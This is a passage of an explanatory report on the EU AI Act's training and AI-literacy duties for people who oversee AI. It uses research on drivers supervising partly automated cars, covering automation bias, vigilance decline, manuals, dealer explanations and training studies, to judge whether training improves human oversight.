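# Training and AI-literacy mandates as a remedy for weak human oversight: the evidence from driver assistance

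## Why compare AI overseers with drivers of partly automated cars?

Human oversight is the task of watching an automated system and correcting, overriding or stopping it when it errs. The overseer may be a driver, a pilot or an employee checking the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while these are in use. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reprints the article, under which oversight is meant in particular for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The Act also calls on organisations to see that overseers have suitable training.

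Overseers often miss errors, and the Act's remedy is training. Drivers of partly automated cars offer some evidence on whether training changes behaviour. For about a decade, these drivers have supervised systems that steer and control speed, while researchers have taught them in various ways and observed what changed.

### How oversight fails

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. One example is an AI tool that examines head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. If the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist may not notice, because she reads the scan quickly after a long run of correct results. She may notice a faint shadow but not understand what it means for the tool's reliability, so she trusts its low score over her own doubt. Or she may understand the problem but not act in time,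 because only a senior colleague, who is in a meeting, can overrule the tool.

Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring fails when cues are unavailable, or when the overseer misses or misinterprets them. Intervention fails when the overseer lacks authority, skill or willingness, or has no workable action to take. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

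*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a related list of conditions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates in plain words. An effective overseer has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise the risk, is in control of herself (not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and wants to do the job properly. A course can supply knowledge but not an override button, and its effect on a tired or bored overseer is much less clear.

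### What a Level 2 driver does

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for automated driving. It defines six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system both steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. On a motorway, for example, the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but it may lose the lane where roadworks have left the markings faint, and the driver then has to steer.

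In its chart for the public, printed in SAE Update (2022), SAE tells drivers "You must constantly supervise these support features" and counts them as driving even when their feet are off the pedals. SAE's levels of automation describe the role a driver should play, whatever the driver actually does. In SAE International's example for the simpler Level 1, a driver who neglects to watch the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

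Partly automated cars vary widely in how often they need the driver's help. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) cites road tests of five Level 2 systems by AAA, the American motoring organisation, which recorded an adverse event such as a lane departure or a failure to slow down about every 8 miles. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of a more advanced vehicle that required its driver to interact with it only every 150 to 250 miles. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts faults and the second counts required interactions. The second vehicle also may not have been a Level 2 car, since the paper uses "partial automation" for Levels 1 to 3.

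Still, the gap matters for anyone supervising. At 60 miles an hour, the first rate means a reminder of the system's limits every eight minutes, while the second means two and a half to four hours without a problem. Researchers call this the irony of automation, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to AI systems that carry out tasks on their own: the more capable the system, the harder it becomes for a person to intervene reliably.

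### Why capable people miss errors

A mental model is a person's understanding of what a system does, when it fails and what it leaves for the person to do. Someone who turns an ordinary thermostat to its maximum to warm a cold flat faster has a wrong mental model. The thermostat only keeps the heating on until the room reaches the set temperature, so the flat warms no faster and then overheats. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, note that a wrong or incomplete mental model of an AI system can lead people to rely on it too much or to leave it unused when it would help. Training can help most directly here, because a teacher can correct a wrong mental model.

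Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Examples include a driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign and one who changes lanes without checking the mirror because the blind-spot light stayed off. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) apply the term only where contrary evidence was within reach, as the sign and the mirror were. They describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during an engine fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with one quarter with a traditional checklist.

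Researchers disagree about why people follow a machine's wrong advice. Some think people accept the machine's answer to save the effort of checking it, while others think people overrate the machine. Teaching people about the system's faults addresses overrating, but it doesn't make checking any less work. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 only a fairly weak link between believing that computers are superior and acting on their wrong advice, although earlier work by the same group had found a strong link where the contrary information was easy to see. Beliefs may therefore matter most when checking is easy. People can also make the opposite error, known as algorithm aversion, in which they reject a system's advice after seeing it fail, even though it outperforms them. A course that focused only on failures could conceivably push some people toward that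 error.

The vigilance decrement is people's tendency to detect fewer rare events the longer they monitor for them. A lifeguard at a quiet pool is more likely to miss a swimmer in trouble late in a long watch than in its first minutes. McWilliams and Ward trace the research to Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, less time than many commutes take, and performance then levels off.

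Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same pattern in a simulated automated car. Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes. Their detection fell steeply and their reactions slowed. By the end, they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). Participants also found the work demanding and stressful, which counts against the idea that they were taking it easy. They knew what to look for and had nothing else to do, so ignorance of the task can hardly explain the decline.

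Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where a crash can't hurt anyone. Of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward tabulate on vigilance in partly automated driving, only two used real roads. The direction of the effect fits decades of work on other monitoring tasks, but its size on motorways is less certain.

### What the two tasks share, and where they differ

A Level 2 driver and an employee who oversees an AI system both supervise something that is usually right, and both are responsible for catching its rare errors, which may come without warning. Gaube and colleagues use a single definition of oversight for both kinds of work, covering fast decisions, such as those in overseeing autonomous vehicles, and slower ones in medicine and the courts. They add that oversight often involves long periods of passive monitoring, for which people are poorly suited.

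The most visible difference is the time available to respond. A driver may have a second or two, while a recruiter who doubts an AI system's ranking of candidates can often wait until the next day. A Level 2 car also carries on unless the driver stops it, whereas many AI tools only make recommendations, which have no effect until somebody accepts them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) bases a taxonomy on this second difference, separating people who help make a decision from overseers who correct it from outside. In this taxonomy, the driver looks more like the overseer of a system that runs by itself than like a clerk who signs off each recommendation.

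Errors can also be harder for AI overseers to see. A driver can see the car drift over a line, but a hiring tool that treats one group unfairly may produce no single decision that looks wrong. Gaube and colleagues note that some warning signs emerge only in aggregate.

A driver usually supervises alone and is in the car if it crashes, whereas an organisation can spread oversight of AI over several people, and a missed error tends to harm someone else, such as a patient or a job applicant. The AI Act's duties apply to organisations that provide or use AI professionally, not to private motorists. These organisations can choose and instruct their overseers, while carmakers can't choose their customers. These differences make the comparison an analogy, so some findings about drivers will carry over better than others.

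### From training to safety in five steps

For training to prevent a harm, five things have to happen in turn:

1. The training reaches the person.
2. The person understands it.
3. The person remembers it when the need arises, which may be months later.
4. It changes what the person does at the critical moment.
5. The changed conduct averts the harm. It will not if the driver brakes too late, or if the employee raises an alarm that nobody answers.

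Researchers who study warnings and persuasion have long used chains of this kind. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, follow a warning through attention, comprehension, beliefs, motivation and behaviour, and treat each stage as a possible bottleneck. The social psychologist William McGuire counted twelve steps between hearing a message and adopting it as a habit. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, *Information-Processing Paradigm*, a person reaches each step only by succeeding at all the earlier ones.

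In two experiments with 120 drivers in total, Zhang and colleagues found that every kind of training they tried generally improved drivers' knowledge. But they found no evidence that any of it led to significantly better decisions about switching the system off where it would not work reliably.

An invented example shows how losses multiply. Suppose that a company has 1,000 overseers and its training reaches 60% of them, or 600. Assume, generously, that all 600 understand it. If 70% of those remember it when it counts, 420 remain, and if half of those act on it, 210 do. Assume finally that acting always averts the harm. The share of overseers whom the training helps is then

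0.60 × 1.00 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.21, or 21%.

No single share looks disastrous, but together they leave nearly four in five overseers with no benefit. If a legal duty brought the training to every overseer and nothing else changed, the share who benefit would rise to 35%. Under less generous assumptions, it would fall. If the training reached 60% of overseers, 80% of those understood it, and 80% of the timely actions worked, about 13% of overseers would benefit.

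The multiplication holds as long as each share counts only the people who completed the previous step. But it assumes that everyone goes through every step in the same order, which is a simplification. A warning light can prompt the right action from a driver who has forgotten the lesson, and another driver may learn a system's limits by running into them, without taking a course. Some of the 210 would have acted correctly without training, so the true gain would be smaller than 21%. The same overseer may also catch an error one day and miss an identical one later.

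We lack real values for most of these shares. Researchers can test drivers' understanding with a questionnaire after a lesson, as Zhang and colleagues did, and can observe what drivers do in a simulator. The harm prevented on real roads is much harder to observe, and Zhang and colleagues call for more research on how training relates to it.

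## What does EU law require of people who oversee AI?

The AI Act sets two standards for the people who work with AI. Under Article 4, organisations that provide or use AI professionally must attend to the AI literacy of their staff. Articles 14 and 26 set a considerably higher standard for high-risk systems, broadly those whose use or product type the Act lists as a serious danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. In July 2026 the EU softened Article 4 and postponed the high-risk duties, so of the two, only the softened Article 4 duty applies until December 2027.

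### The duty of AI literacy

Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition covers providers (bodies that develop an AI system and market it or put it into service), deployers (bodies that use one professionally) and the people affected by the system. It is mostly about what people know. The word "skills" could cover some conduct, but the definition doesn't mention noticing an error or acting on one.

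The original Article 4 applied from 2 February 2025. It required both kinds of organisation to take steps to ensure, "to their best extent", that employees and others who ran or used AI for them, such as contractors, had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The organisations had to consider what these people already knew, where the system would be used and on whom. A bank would presumably have to give more training to a clerk who works with credit scores than to a designer who generates pictures for the newsletter.

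*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the article on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, considering the same circumstances. A new sentence clarifies that they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission and the Member States must help providers and deployers, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

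The amended article on AI literacy, as published, no longer contains the phrase "a sufficient level". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, prints the old and new wording together, and the phrase occurs only in the old. Some summaries are misleading on this point. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert from another law firm, describes the new duty as one to support "a sufficient level" of literacy. Under the old wording, an authority could ask what level a job required and whether the employer had aimed at it. Now it can ask whether the employer took measures and whether they suit the people and the setting, but the article sets no level for judging them.

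The change to Article 4 of the EU AI Act removed the stated, if vague, target for the effort it requires. The words "to their best extent" already made the old duty one of effort, and the Commission had already told employers in its 2025 guidance that they needn't measure what their staff knew. Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, a guide for freelancers, passes on the view that a duty to achieve a result has become a duty to make an effort, which overstates the change.

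Lawyers also disagree about which systems Article 4 covers. Cabral (2025) concludes that it can't apply to systems for which the Act creates no rights or obligations, such as an ordinary spam filter, because the definition of literacy refers to people's rights and obligations under the Act. The 2026 regulation is hard to reconcile with this reading, since its preamble describes the old article as binding "all providers and deployers of AI systems". The dispute doesn't affect people who oversee high-risk systems, because both readings cover those systems.

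### How the duty came to be softened

The European Commission proposed changing the AI Act's literacy duty on 19 November 2025. It said it wanted to require itself and the Member States to foster AI literacy. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reported that the proposal would replace the mandatory duty in Article 4. A hospital that trained nobody would then not be in breach of any literacy duty under the Act.

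In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which the Commission had consulted, objected to lifting the duty from organisations. The European Parliament also objected. According to the website SAIG, Parliament and the Council, which represents the Member States, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The compromise keeps a binding but weaker duty on organisations and gives public authorities a new duty to support them.

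Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The vote is weak evidence of what members thought of literacy, because it also covered the postponed deadlines and a ban on apps that make fake nude images. Lawmakers were also under time pressure. According to White & Case, they split the AI rules off from the rest of the package so that the new deadlines would take effect before the high-risk duties began to apply on 2 August. The new deadlines took effect six days before that date.

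The European Union says in the preamble that it softened Article 4 because stringent obligations wouldn't suit every kind of organisation and because they add a compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. It mentions data on the burden but gives no figures. It also offers no evidence on whether the old duty had improved anyone's AI literacy after 18 months.

### The stricter duties for high-risk systems

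The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters and AI used in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk AI. For such systems, the law divides the work of preparing an overseer between the provider and the deployer.

Article 14(4) concerns how the provider supplies the system. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

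- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A radiologist might use an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The provider might tell her how often the tool misses small bleeds, explain what its probability score means, and make sure she can file a report that contradicts it. An inspector could check all three by reading the manual and trying the software. Her awareness of automation bias is harder to inspect, because it is a state of mind and has to last through the working day.

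Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Cabral reads this as calling for deeper and more specialised knowledge than Article 4 does. On this reading, an overseer must know the particular system, whereas other staff need a general grasp of the systems around them. Training alone cannot satisfy the article, because a radiologist who may not overrule the tool lacks authority, however well the hospital has trained her. The article leaves open what counts as "necessary", as it sets no hours of instruction and no examination.

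Neither duty applies yet. Both start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The EU attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The postponement doesn't affect Article 4 because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act.

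Some systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same type and model face no additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. Article 111(2), which sets out this grace period, uses the term "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers. A recruiter who keeps using an unchanged CV-sorting tool from 2026 might therefore never come under Article 26(2). How often that will happen depends on how often providers redesign their software, and many do so frequently.

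### What counts as proof, and who checks

The Commission asks for little paperwork under Article 4. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers first published in 2025, says that organisations need no certificate and do not have to measure employees' knowledge, though they can keep an internal record of training or other guidance. At a minimum, staff should have a general understanding of AI, and the organisation should consider its own role, the risks of its systems and what its staff already know. The Commission also warns that asking staff to read the instructions for use may not be enough. Employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements, for instance, should be told that it sometimes makes things up.

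The Commission wrote these answers for the old wording. Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) dates the latest update of the answers to 27 July 2026, the day the amendment took effect. Clemens quotes the updated version, under which an internal record is still acceptable.

National regulators recommend somewhat more. *AI literacy*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that enforces the Act in Germany, already follows the amended article. It advises organisations to record each measure's type, content, length and participants, to evaluate regularly whether the measures met their objectives, and to offer refresher training as systems change. The Dutch data-protection authority's four-step plan also ends with evaluation, according to SAIG. These are only recommendations, so an organisation that never evaluates its course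 doesn't break Article 4 for that reason alone.

Since 2 August 2026, national market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, have been responsible for enforcing Article 4. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, including their use within the provider's own corporate group. A typical hospital or recruitment agency answers to its national authority.

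The penalties for breaching Article 4 are uncertain. Cabral notes that Article 99(3) to (5), which sets the Act's main fines, includes none for such a breach. Member States may create their own penalties under Article 99(1), and the European Commission says that national authorities could impose them in proportion to the case. It thinks a penalty is more likely if someone can prove that a lack of training caused an incident. Cabral worries that separate national penalties will make enforcement uneven, and doubts that authorities will prioritise a duty that the main fines don't cover. By contrast, once Article 26 applies, a deployer that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for smaller firms.

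Organisations have another reason to keep records, because the Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results.

### A recruiter with an attendance list

Suppose a recruitment agency uses software to rank applicants by their CVs. In March 2027 it gives its 40 recruiters a two-hour course on how the software works, where it tends to go wrong and what automation bias is. All 40 sign the attendance list, and the agency files it.

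| Duty | Does the course meet it? | What the list leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 (in force) | Probably, if the agency fitted the course to its recruiters, its software and its applicants | What the course covered |
| Article 26(2), training and competence (from 2 December 2027) | In part: the recruiters have had some training | Whether they can recognise a bad ranking |
| Article 26(2), authority and support (from 2 December 2027) | No | Whether they may overrule the software, and have time to |
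| Article 14(4) (from 2 December 2027) | No, this duty falls on the provider | Whether the software allows proper oversight |

A hospital with the same list for an AI tool in a medical device would be in much the same position, but its stricter duties would start in August 2028.

Of the five steps from training to safety, the attendance list documents only the first, that the training reached people. Interface similarly distinguishes completion records, which can show that a measure took place, from an assessment, which could show whether understanding improved. For people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, it recommends a documented assessment of competence, which their organisation would review every year or whenever the system changes. Such an assessment would give the agency evidence about the second step and, if repeated months later, about the third.

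The agency would file the same attendance list whether or not the course changed how its recruiters work. To measure any change, it would have to watch them at work. It could mix 50 fictitious CVs, all wrongly ranked, into the ordinary flow and count how many the recruiters correct before and after the course. A rise from 15 to 16 would mean the course had changed almost nothing, while a rise from 15 to 40 would be a remarkable success.

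Article 4 doesn't require such a test. Article 26(2) might come to require something like it if regulators or courts decide that an agency can't know its overseers are competent without checking, but for now this is a guess.

### Is awareness of automation bias any protection?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that Article 14 places the awareness requirement on providers. Automation bias also depends on the system's design and the conditions in which people use it, which they say the Act doesn't adequately address. They question whether the law should require awareness of the bias rather than regulate the risk directly, and they expect the requirement to be hard to enforce.

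Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires that overseers be "enabled" to remain aware of automation bias. A provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual does this, and an authority would struggle to prove that a particular overseer was unaware at a particular time. Even perfect awareness might not help much. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after someone has measured them. If automation bias works the same way, a radiologist could pass a test on it and still trust a wrong score later that day.

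The comparison has limits. Someone who knows about the illusion can use a ruler, and a radiologist who knows about automation bias can form her own view of a scan before she looks at the score. Awareness may help when it leads to such a habit. But the habit takes time, and whether she keeps it up will depend partly on how many scans the hospital expects her to read in an hour.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for it. One rule in the Act requires more than awareness. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical trait, Article 14(5) generally forbids the deployer to act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This safeguard doesn't depend on the first person remembering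 to be sceptical, although two people can make the same mistake. Article 9(5) also ranks safer design ahead of training as a measure against risk. The awareness clause is thus one of several safeguards, and the criticism applies most strongly where an organisation treats it as the main one.

### The case for a flexible duty

There are reasonable arguments for the softer Article 4. It applies both to a hospital group and to a freelancer who drafts proposals with a chatbot, and Clemens thinks a one-page note on AI use and a short training record are enough for the freelancer. A fixed syllabus would be too much for the freelancer or too little for the hospital group. The number of organisations involved is also growing fast. Interface cites figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showing that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.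 In its statement *EU AI Act* (2026), the German learning platform AI Campus welcomed the new wording as pragmatic and was glad that the duty had survived at all. AI Campus supplies AI courses, so it has an interest in the matter.

A better argument is that an authority can't enforce a "sufficient level" of literacy without some way of telling who has reached it. Interface cites a 2024 review of AI-literacy tests, which found that the validated ones were designed for students and the general public, and that few had undergone more than basic checks. There was therefore no proven test for nurses or credit officers. An authority that insisted on a level would probably have ended up counting certificates. Interface warns that certification at this stage could turn into box-ticking and encourage untested courses, and it wants a validated way to measure literacy first.

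These arguments are much weaker for high-risk systems. The burden on small firms that use everyday tools does not justify relaxing the rules for a hospital whose overseers are supposed to catch missed bleeds. Article 26(2) of the Act would address this by requiring more where errors do more harm, but the regulation that relaxed the general duty also postponed that article. Other law fills part of the gap in the meantime. Cabral points out that where an AI system processes personal data, as CV-sorting software does, EU data-protection rules may also require the organisation to train its staff.

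## What do drivers learn from manuals and dealers?

Drivers usually learn about their car's automation without taking a course. Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026), in *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies*, list dealerships, owner's manuals, the car's displays, and trial and error as the sources that earlier studies commonly mention. The manual is roughly like the instructions that come with an AI system, and the dealer's explanation is like an employer's briefing on new software.

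Most of this research covers driver assistance in general, not only Level 2. Driver assistance includes adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, and blind-spot monitors, which only give warnings. A Level 2 driver has more to learn because the car also steers.

### What is in the manual, and who reads it?

Few people read a car manual from cover to cover. *Is a flick-through enough?* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, Tichon and Briant, 2021) cites a survey by Mehlenbacher and colleagues in which 41% of respondents had not read the manual for the car they drove most. Of those who had, 5.2% had read more than 90% of it, or about 3% of all respondents. That survey concerned cars without driver assistance. Pitane Blue (2020) reports that in a later survey by the ANWB, the Dutch motoring organisation, more than a quarter of buyers had studied the manual.

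Drivers don't need to read the whole manual, though. Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues examined the manuals of nine of the ten best-selling cars in Australia in 2018. The manuals averaged 637 pages, but only about six pages dealt with cruise control and about eight with blind-spot monitoring. An owner who knew roughly where to look could probably read both parts in half an hour.

The researchers checked whether each part covered seven topics. The table gives their results for five of them. Two of the nine cars had no blind-spot monitor.

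| Topic | Cruise control (9 manuals) | Blind-spot monitoring (7 manuals) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which the system does not work properly | 9 | 6 |
| Errors that can occur in ordinary use | 9 | 7 |
| Reminder that the system does not replace careful driving | 8 | 7 |
| What to do about a malfunction | 6 | 6 |
| Advice to read the instructions before using the system | 1 | 2 |

The manufacturers' manuals would mostly pass an inspection that checked only whether they documented the systems' limits, but the wording is so conditional that the limits are hard to use. Mitsubishi's manual for the ASX lists "some" of the situations in which the blind-spot monitor "may not detect a vehicle", including when a small motorcycle or bicycle is behind the car and when a vehicle stays alongside at nearly the same speed. Ford's manual for the Ranger warns that bridges, tunnels and safety barriers can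 make adaptive cruise control brake late or unexpectedly "on rare occasions".

A driver who has read these warnings knows that failures happen, but not how often to expect them, and Mitsubishi says its list is incomplete. The warnings aren't necessarily vague through carelessness, because no manufacturer can test its car in every situation. A medical AI provider that has tested its tool on thousands of scans can count the errors and give more exact warnings.

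The language is also harder than it should be. Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues used the Gunning Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a person needs to understand a text on first reading. The manuals averaged 11.5, above the six to eight recommended for texts that almost everyone has to read. The last part of the Hyundai i30's cruise-control instructions scored 23. Still, the average is just under 12, the usual maximum for a wide audience, so difficult language can't be the main reason people don't read the manual.

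### What do sellers explain?

Sellers seem to reach more buyers than manuals do, but they tend to leave out the systems' limitations. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020), in *How are car buyers and car sellers currently informed about ADAS?*, surveyed car buyers and sellers across the Netherlands. Almost a quarter of the buyers had received no information about the driver assistance in the car they bought. Only 9% of those who had, or about 7% of all buyers, could try the systems before taking the car home. According to The Next Web (2020), buyers heard mainly about basic handling and functions, without details of the limitations. Almost 40% of the sellers had received too little information or none.

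In the ANWB's survey from the same year, only a fifth of respondents had received any explanation from the salesperson. The results may differ because the two surveys asked about different things. A brochure, for instance, counts as information but hardly as an explanation.

Even buyers who report training may not have had much. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by Lubkowski and colleagues of 223 owners who worked for one American company. Three quarters said the dealership had trained them, but only a sixth of these, or about one owner in eight overall, called the training formal. The others had been given "an informal overview" without much detail.

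Abraham, McAnulty and colleagues (2017), in *Case Study of Today's Automotive Dealerships*, interviewed salespeople at 18 dealerships around Boston in the context of a possible purchase. A few gave plainly inaccurate information about a safety-critical system. Ford and Chevrolet dealers performed worst. Subaru's staff were well trained, and BMW had separate staff, known as "geniuses", to teach customers about the technology. The study covered only about three dealerships for each of six brands, so it is better evidence that dealers vary than that any one brand is bad.

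A more recent British test had better results. A reporter for Autocar's *Quarter of motorists unhappy with ADAS as 'trust gap' widens* posed as a buyer at four new-car dealers and a used-car supermarket, and his experience was positive overall. The Volkswagen dealer, for example, correctly told him that the systems only assist the driver. That is the most important thing for a buyer to know, but it leaves out where the systems fail.

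For *Hva slags informasjon får bilkjøpere om førerstøttesystemer?*, Uhlving and Blom (2025) interviewed people in the Norwegian car trade and surveyed dealers across the country. Most new-car dealers explain the systems to the customer, usually in most detail when they hand over the car, but few have guidelines on what to cover. They concentrate on what the systems can do and how to switch them on and off. They explain limits and sources of error less consistently, and they seldom demonstrate anything. Customers hear a great deal in a short time, and many aren't interested until they have driven the car for a while. Much of this evidence comes from the dealers themselves, who may well overstate how thorough their explanations are.

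The latest large survey suggests that most sellers still don't explain the systems' limits. Mason and colleagues questioned 3,466 American drivers in August and September 2025. Fewer than one in six buyers, whether of new or used cars, said the seller had told them what conditions the systems need or when they might not work as expected.

People who drive someone else's car are told even less. Only a small proportion of borrowers said anyone had talked to them about the car's adaptive cruise control or lane centring, and the proportion among renters was about half as large. Most used the systems anyway. Similarly, if an employer trains only the regular overseers, the colleague who covers their holidays will oversee the system without training.

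### How much do owners know?

Many drivers don't know which systems their car has. Mason and colleagues cite a Dutch survey of more than 1,300 drivers by Harms and colleagues, in which between 65% and 83% of those whose cars had driver assistance were unaware of it. Awareness was much higher among American buyers. In a 2023 study by Reagan and colleagues, about 81% of new-car buyers and 71% of used-car buyers knew that their car had the systems studied. Part of the difference could be because the Dutch respondents were business drivers, who may not have chosen their own cars.

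Owning a driver-assistance system teaches people little about its limits. In DeGuzman and Donmez's 2021 test of knowledge about adaptive cruise control, owners scored 52% overall and non-owners 47%, according to Mason and colleagues. Owners knew about as little as non-owners about the system's limitations, and large proportions of both groups answered many questions incorrectly. The researchers had excluded non-owners who had driven with the system. About 12% of the owners had never used theirs, but that is too few to explain why owners scored only slightly higher.

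In their own survey, Mason and colleagues asked drivers to mark 28 statements as true or false. One was that adaptive cruise control brakes with full power when a frontal crash is imminent (false), and another was that sun glare may affect lane centring (true). A driver who guessed every answer would get about half right. Buyers of new cars and buyers of used cars did equally well, and the researchers describe both groups' understanding as "moderate but incomplete".

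Yet the new-car buyers believed they understood the systems better. Sellers had spent slightly more time explaining the systems to them and had more often praised the technology. The sales talk may not have caused the extra confidence, because the new-car buyers were also a little older and better off. Whatever its cause, confidence without knowledge is bad for any kind of oversight, because people who feel well informed have little reason to look anything up.

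The sample probably makes drivers look better informed than they are. The respondents were paid volunteers from an online platform who had all reported driving a car with one of these systems in the past three months. The researchers removed 254 of them who said, when the main survey began, that they weren't familiar with any of the systems. Some may have answered carelessly the first time, but others may have been using a system without knowing what it was.

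It is hard to tell whether drivers' knowledge has improved over the years because the surveys differ in country, questions and respondents. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety is developing a set of surveys that it could repeat every year, according to its project plan, *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026).

### What does trial and error teach?

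Drivers learn by trial and error what manuals and dealers don't teach them. In the survey by Mason and colleagues, almost three quarters of buyers had tried to learn about their car's adaptive cruise control, most of them by driving with it or by consulting the manual. Learning on the road is attractive because it takes no extra time, concerns the driver's own car, and answers questions as they arise.

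Formal instruction is hard to time. The National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025) relays a recommendation to train people before they first drive with a system, because they often form their expectations soon after they start using it. But Uhlving and Blom found that many customers look for information only after they have driven the car for some time. If both are right, the best time to teach drivers is before many of them want information. A dealer may never see the customer again, but an employer can give a short introduction on the first day and a longer session a month later, when staff have questions.

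Experience teaches common limits well. With an error every 8 miles or so, as in AAA's road tests, an owner soon learns that the car sometimes loses its lane. Rare limits are another matter. Suppose that a fault occurs at random, on average once in every *r* miles. The chance that a driver has met it at least once after *m* miles is

1 − e^(−*m*/*r*).

A driver is practically certain to see a fault within 1,000 miles if it occurs every 50 miles on average. If it occurs every 20,000 miles, the chance is about 5% after 1,000 miles and still only 39% after 10,000, so most owners would drive for a year or so without seeing it. Real faults cluster on particular roads and in particular weather rather than occurring at random, so a driver who always takes the same route may never see a fault that is common elsewhere.

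Experience can also undo what drivers learn from the manual. A Ranger owner may read that bridges occasionally cause late or unexpected braking and be wary at the first few she crosses. After 200 bridges without trouble, she takes the warning for a legal formality. She is right that the fault is rare, but wrong to stop being ready for it. In a study of 30 drivers described in AAA Western and Central New York's *Trust but Verify*, people became more comfortable with driver assistance over weeks of use and tended to pay less attention to driving.

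Kim and colleagues interviewed 14 driving instructors in four European countries who taught short courses on driver assistance. The trainees had been driving for more than 15 years on average. The instructors said that many trainees didn't know that their cars had the systems or how to use them, and that others thought adaptive cruise control could cope with all driving conditions. One instructor remembered an older man who had asked a service centre to switch off all the systems. The instructors have an interest in finding that drivers need courses, but their examples are consistent with the surveys.

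Trial and error works worst when the error is hard to notice. A driver can feel a car drift out of its lane, but when a blind-spot monitor misses a motorcycle, its light stays off, as it does when the lane is empty. Drivers who check the mirror see the motorcycle and learn something about the monitor, while those who have stopped checking learn nothing if the motorcyclist brakes in time, and may even count the manoeuvre as another success for the system. Many errors in AI oversight are similarly hard to notice. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "no bleed" result may see nothing unusual that day, and she will learn from the mistake only if somebody at the hospital later traces the missed bleed back to her and tells her.

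## Does structured training change what drivers know and do?

Manuals, dealers and experience leave most drivers with an incomplete understanding of their car's automation. To test whether a course works better, researchers have taught drivers in a laboratory or on a test track and then watched them drive, usually in a simulator. A course could change what drivers know, how well they handle the controls and, most directly relevant to safety, whether they step in when the system can't handle a situation.

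In the experiments, courses consistently improved drivers' knowledge, at least on the day of the training. The evidence is mixed on whether they help drivers step in when needed, and most of the groups were so small that researchers could easily have missed a useful effect.

### How Zhang and colleagues trained 120 drivers

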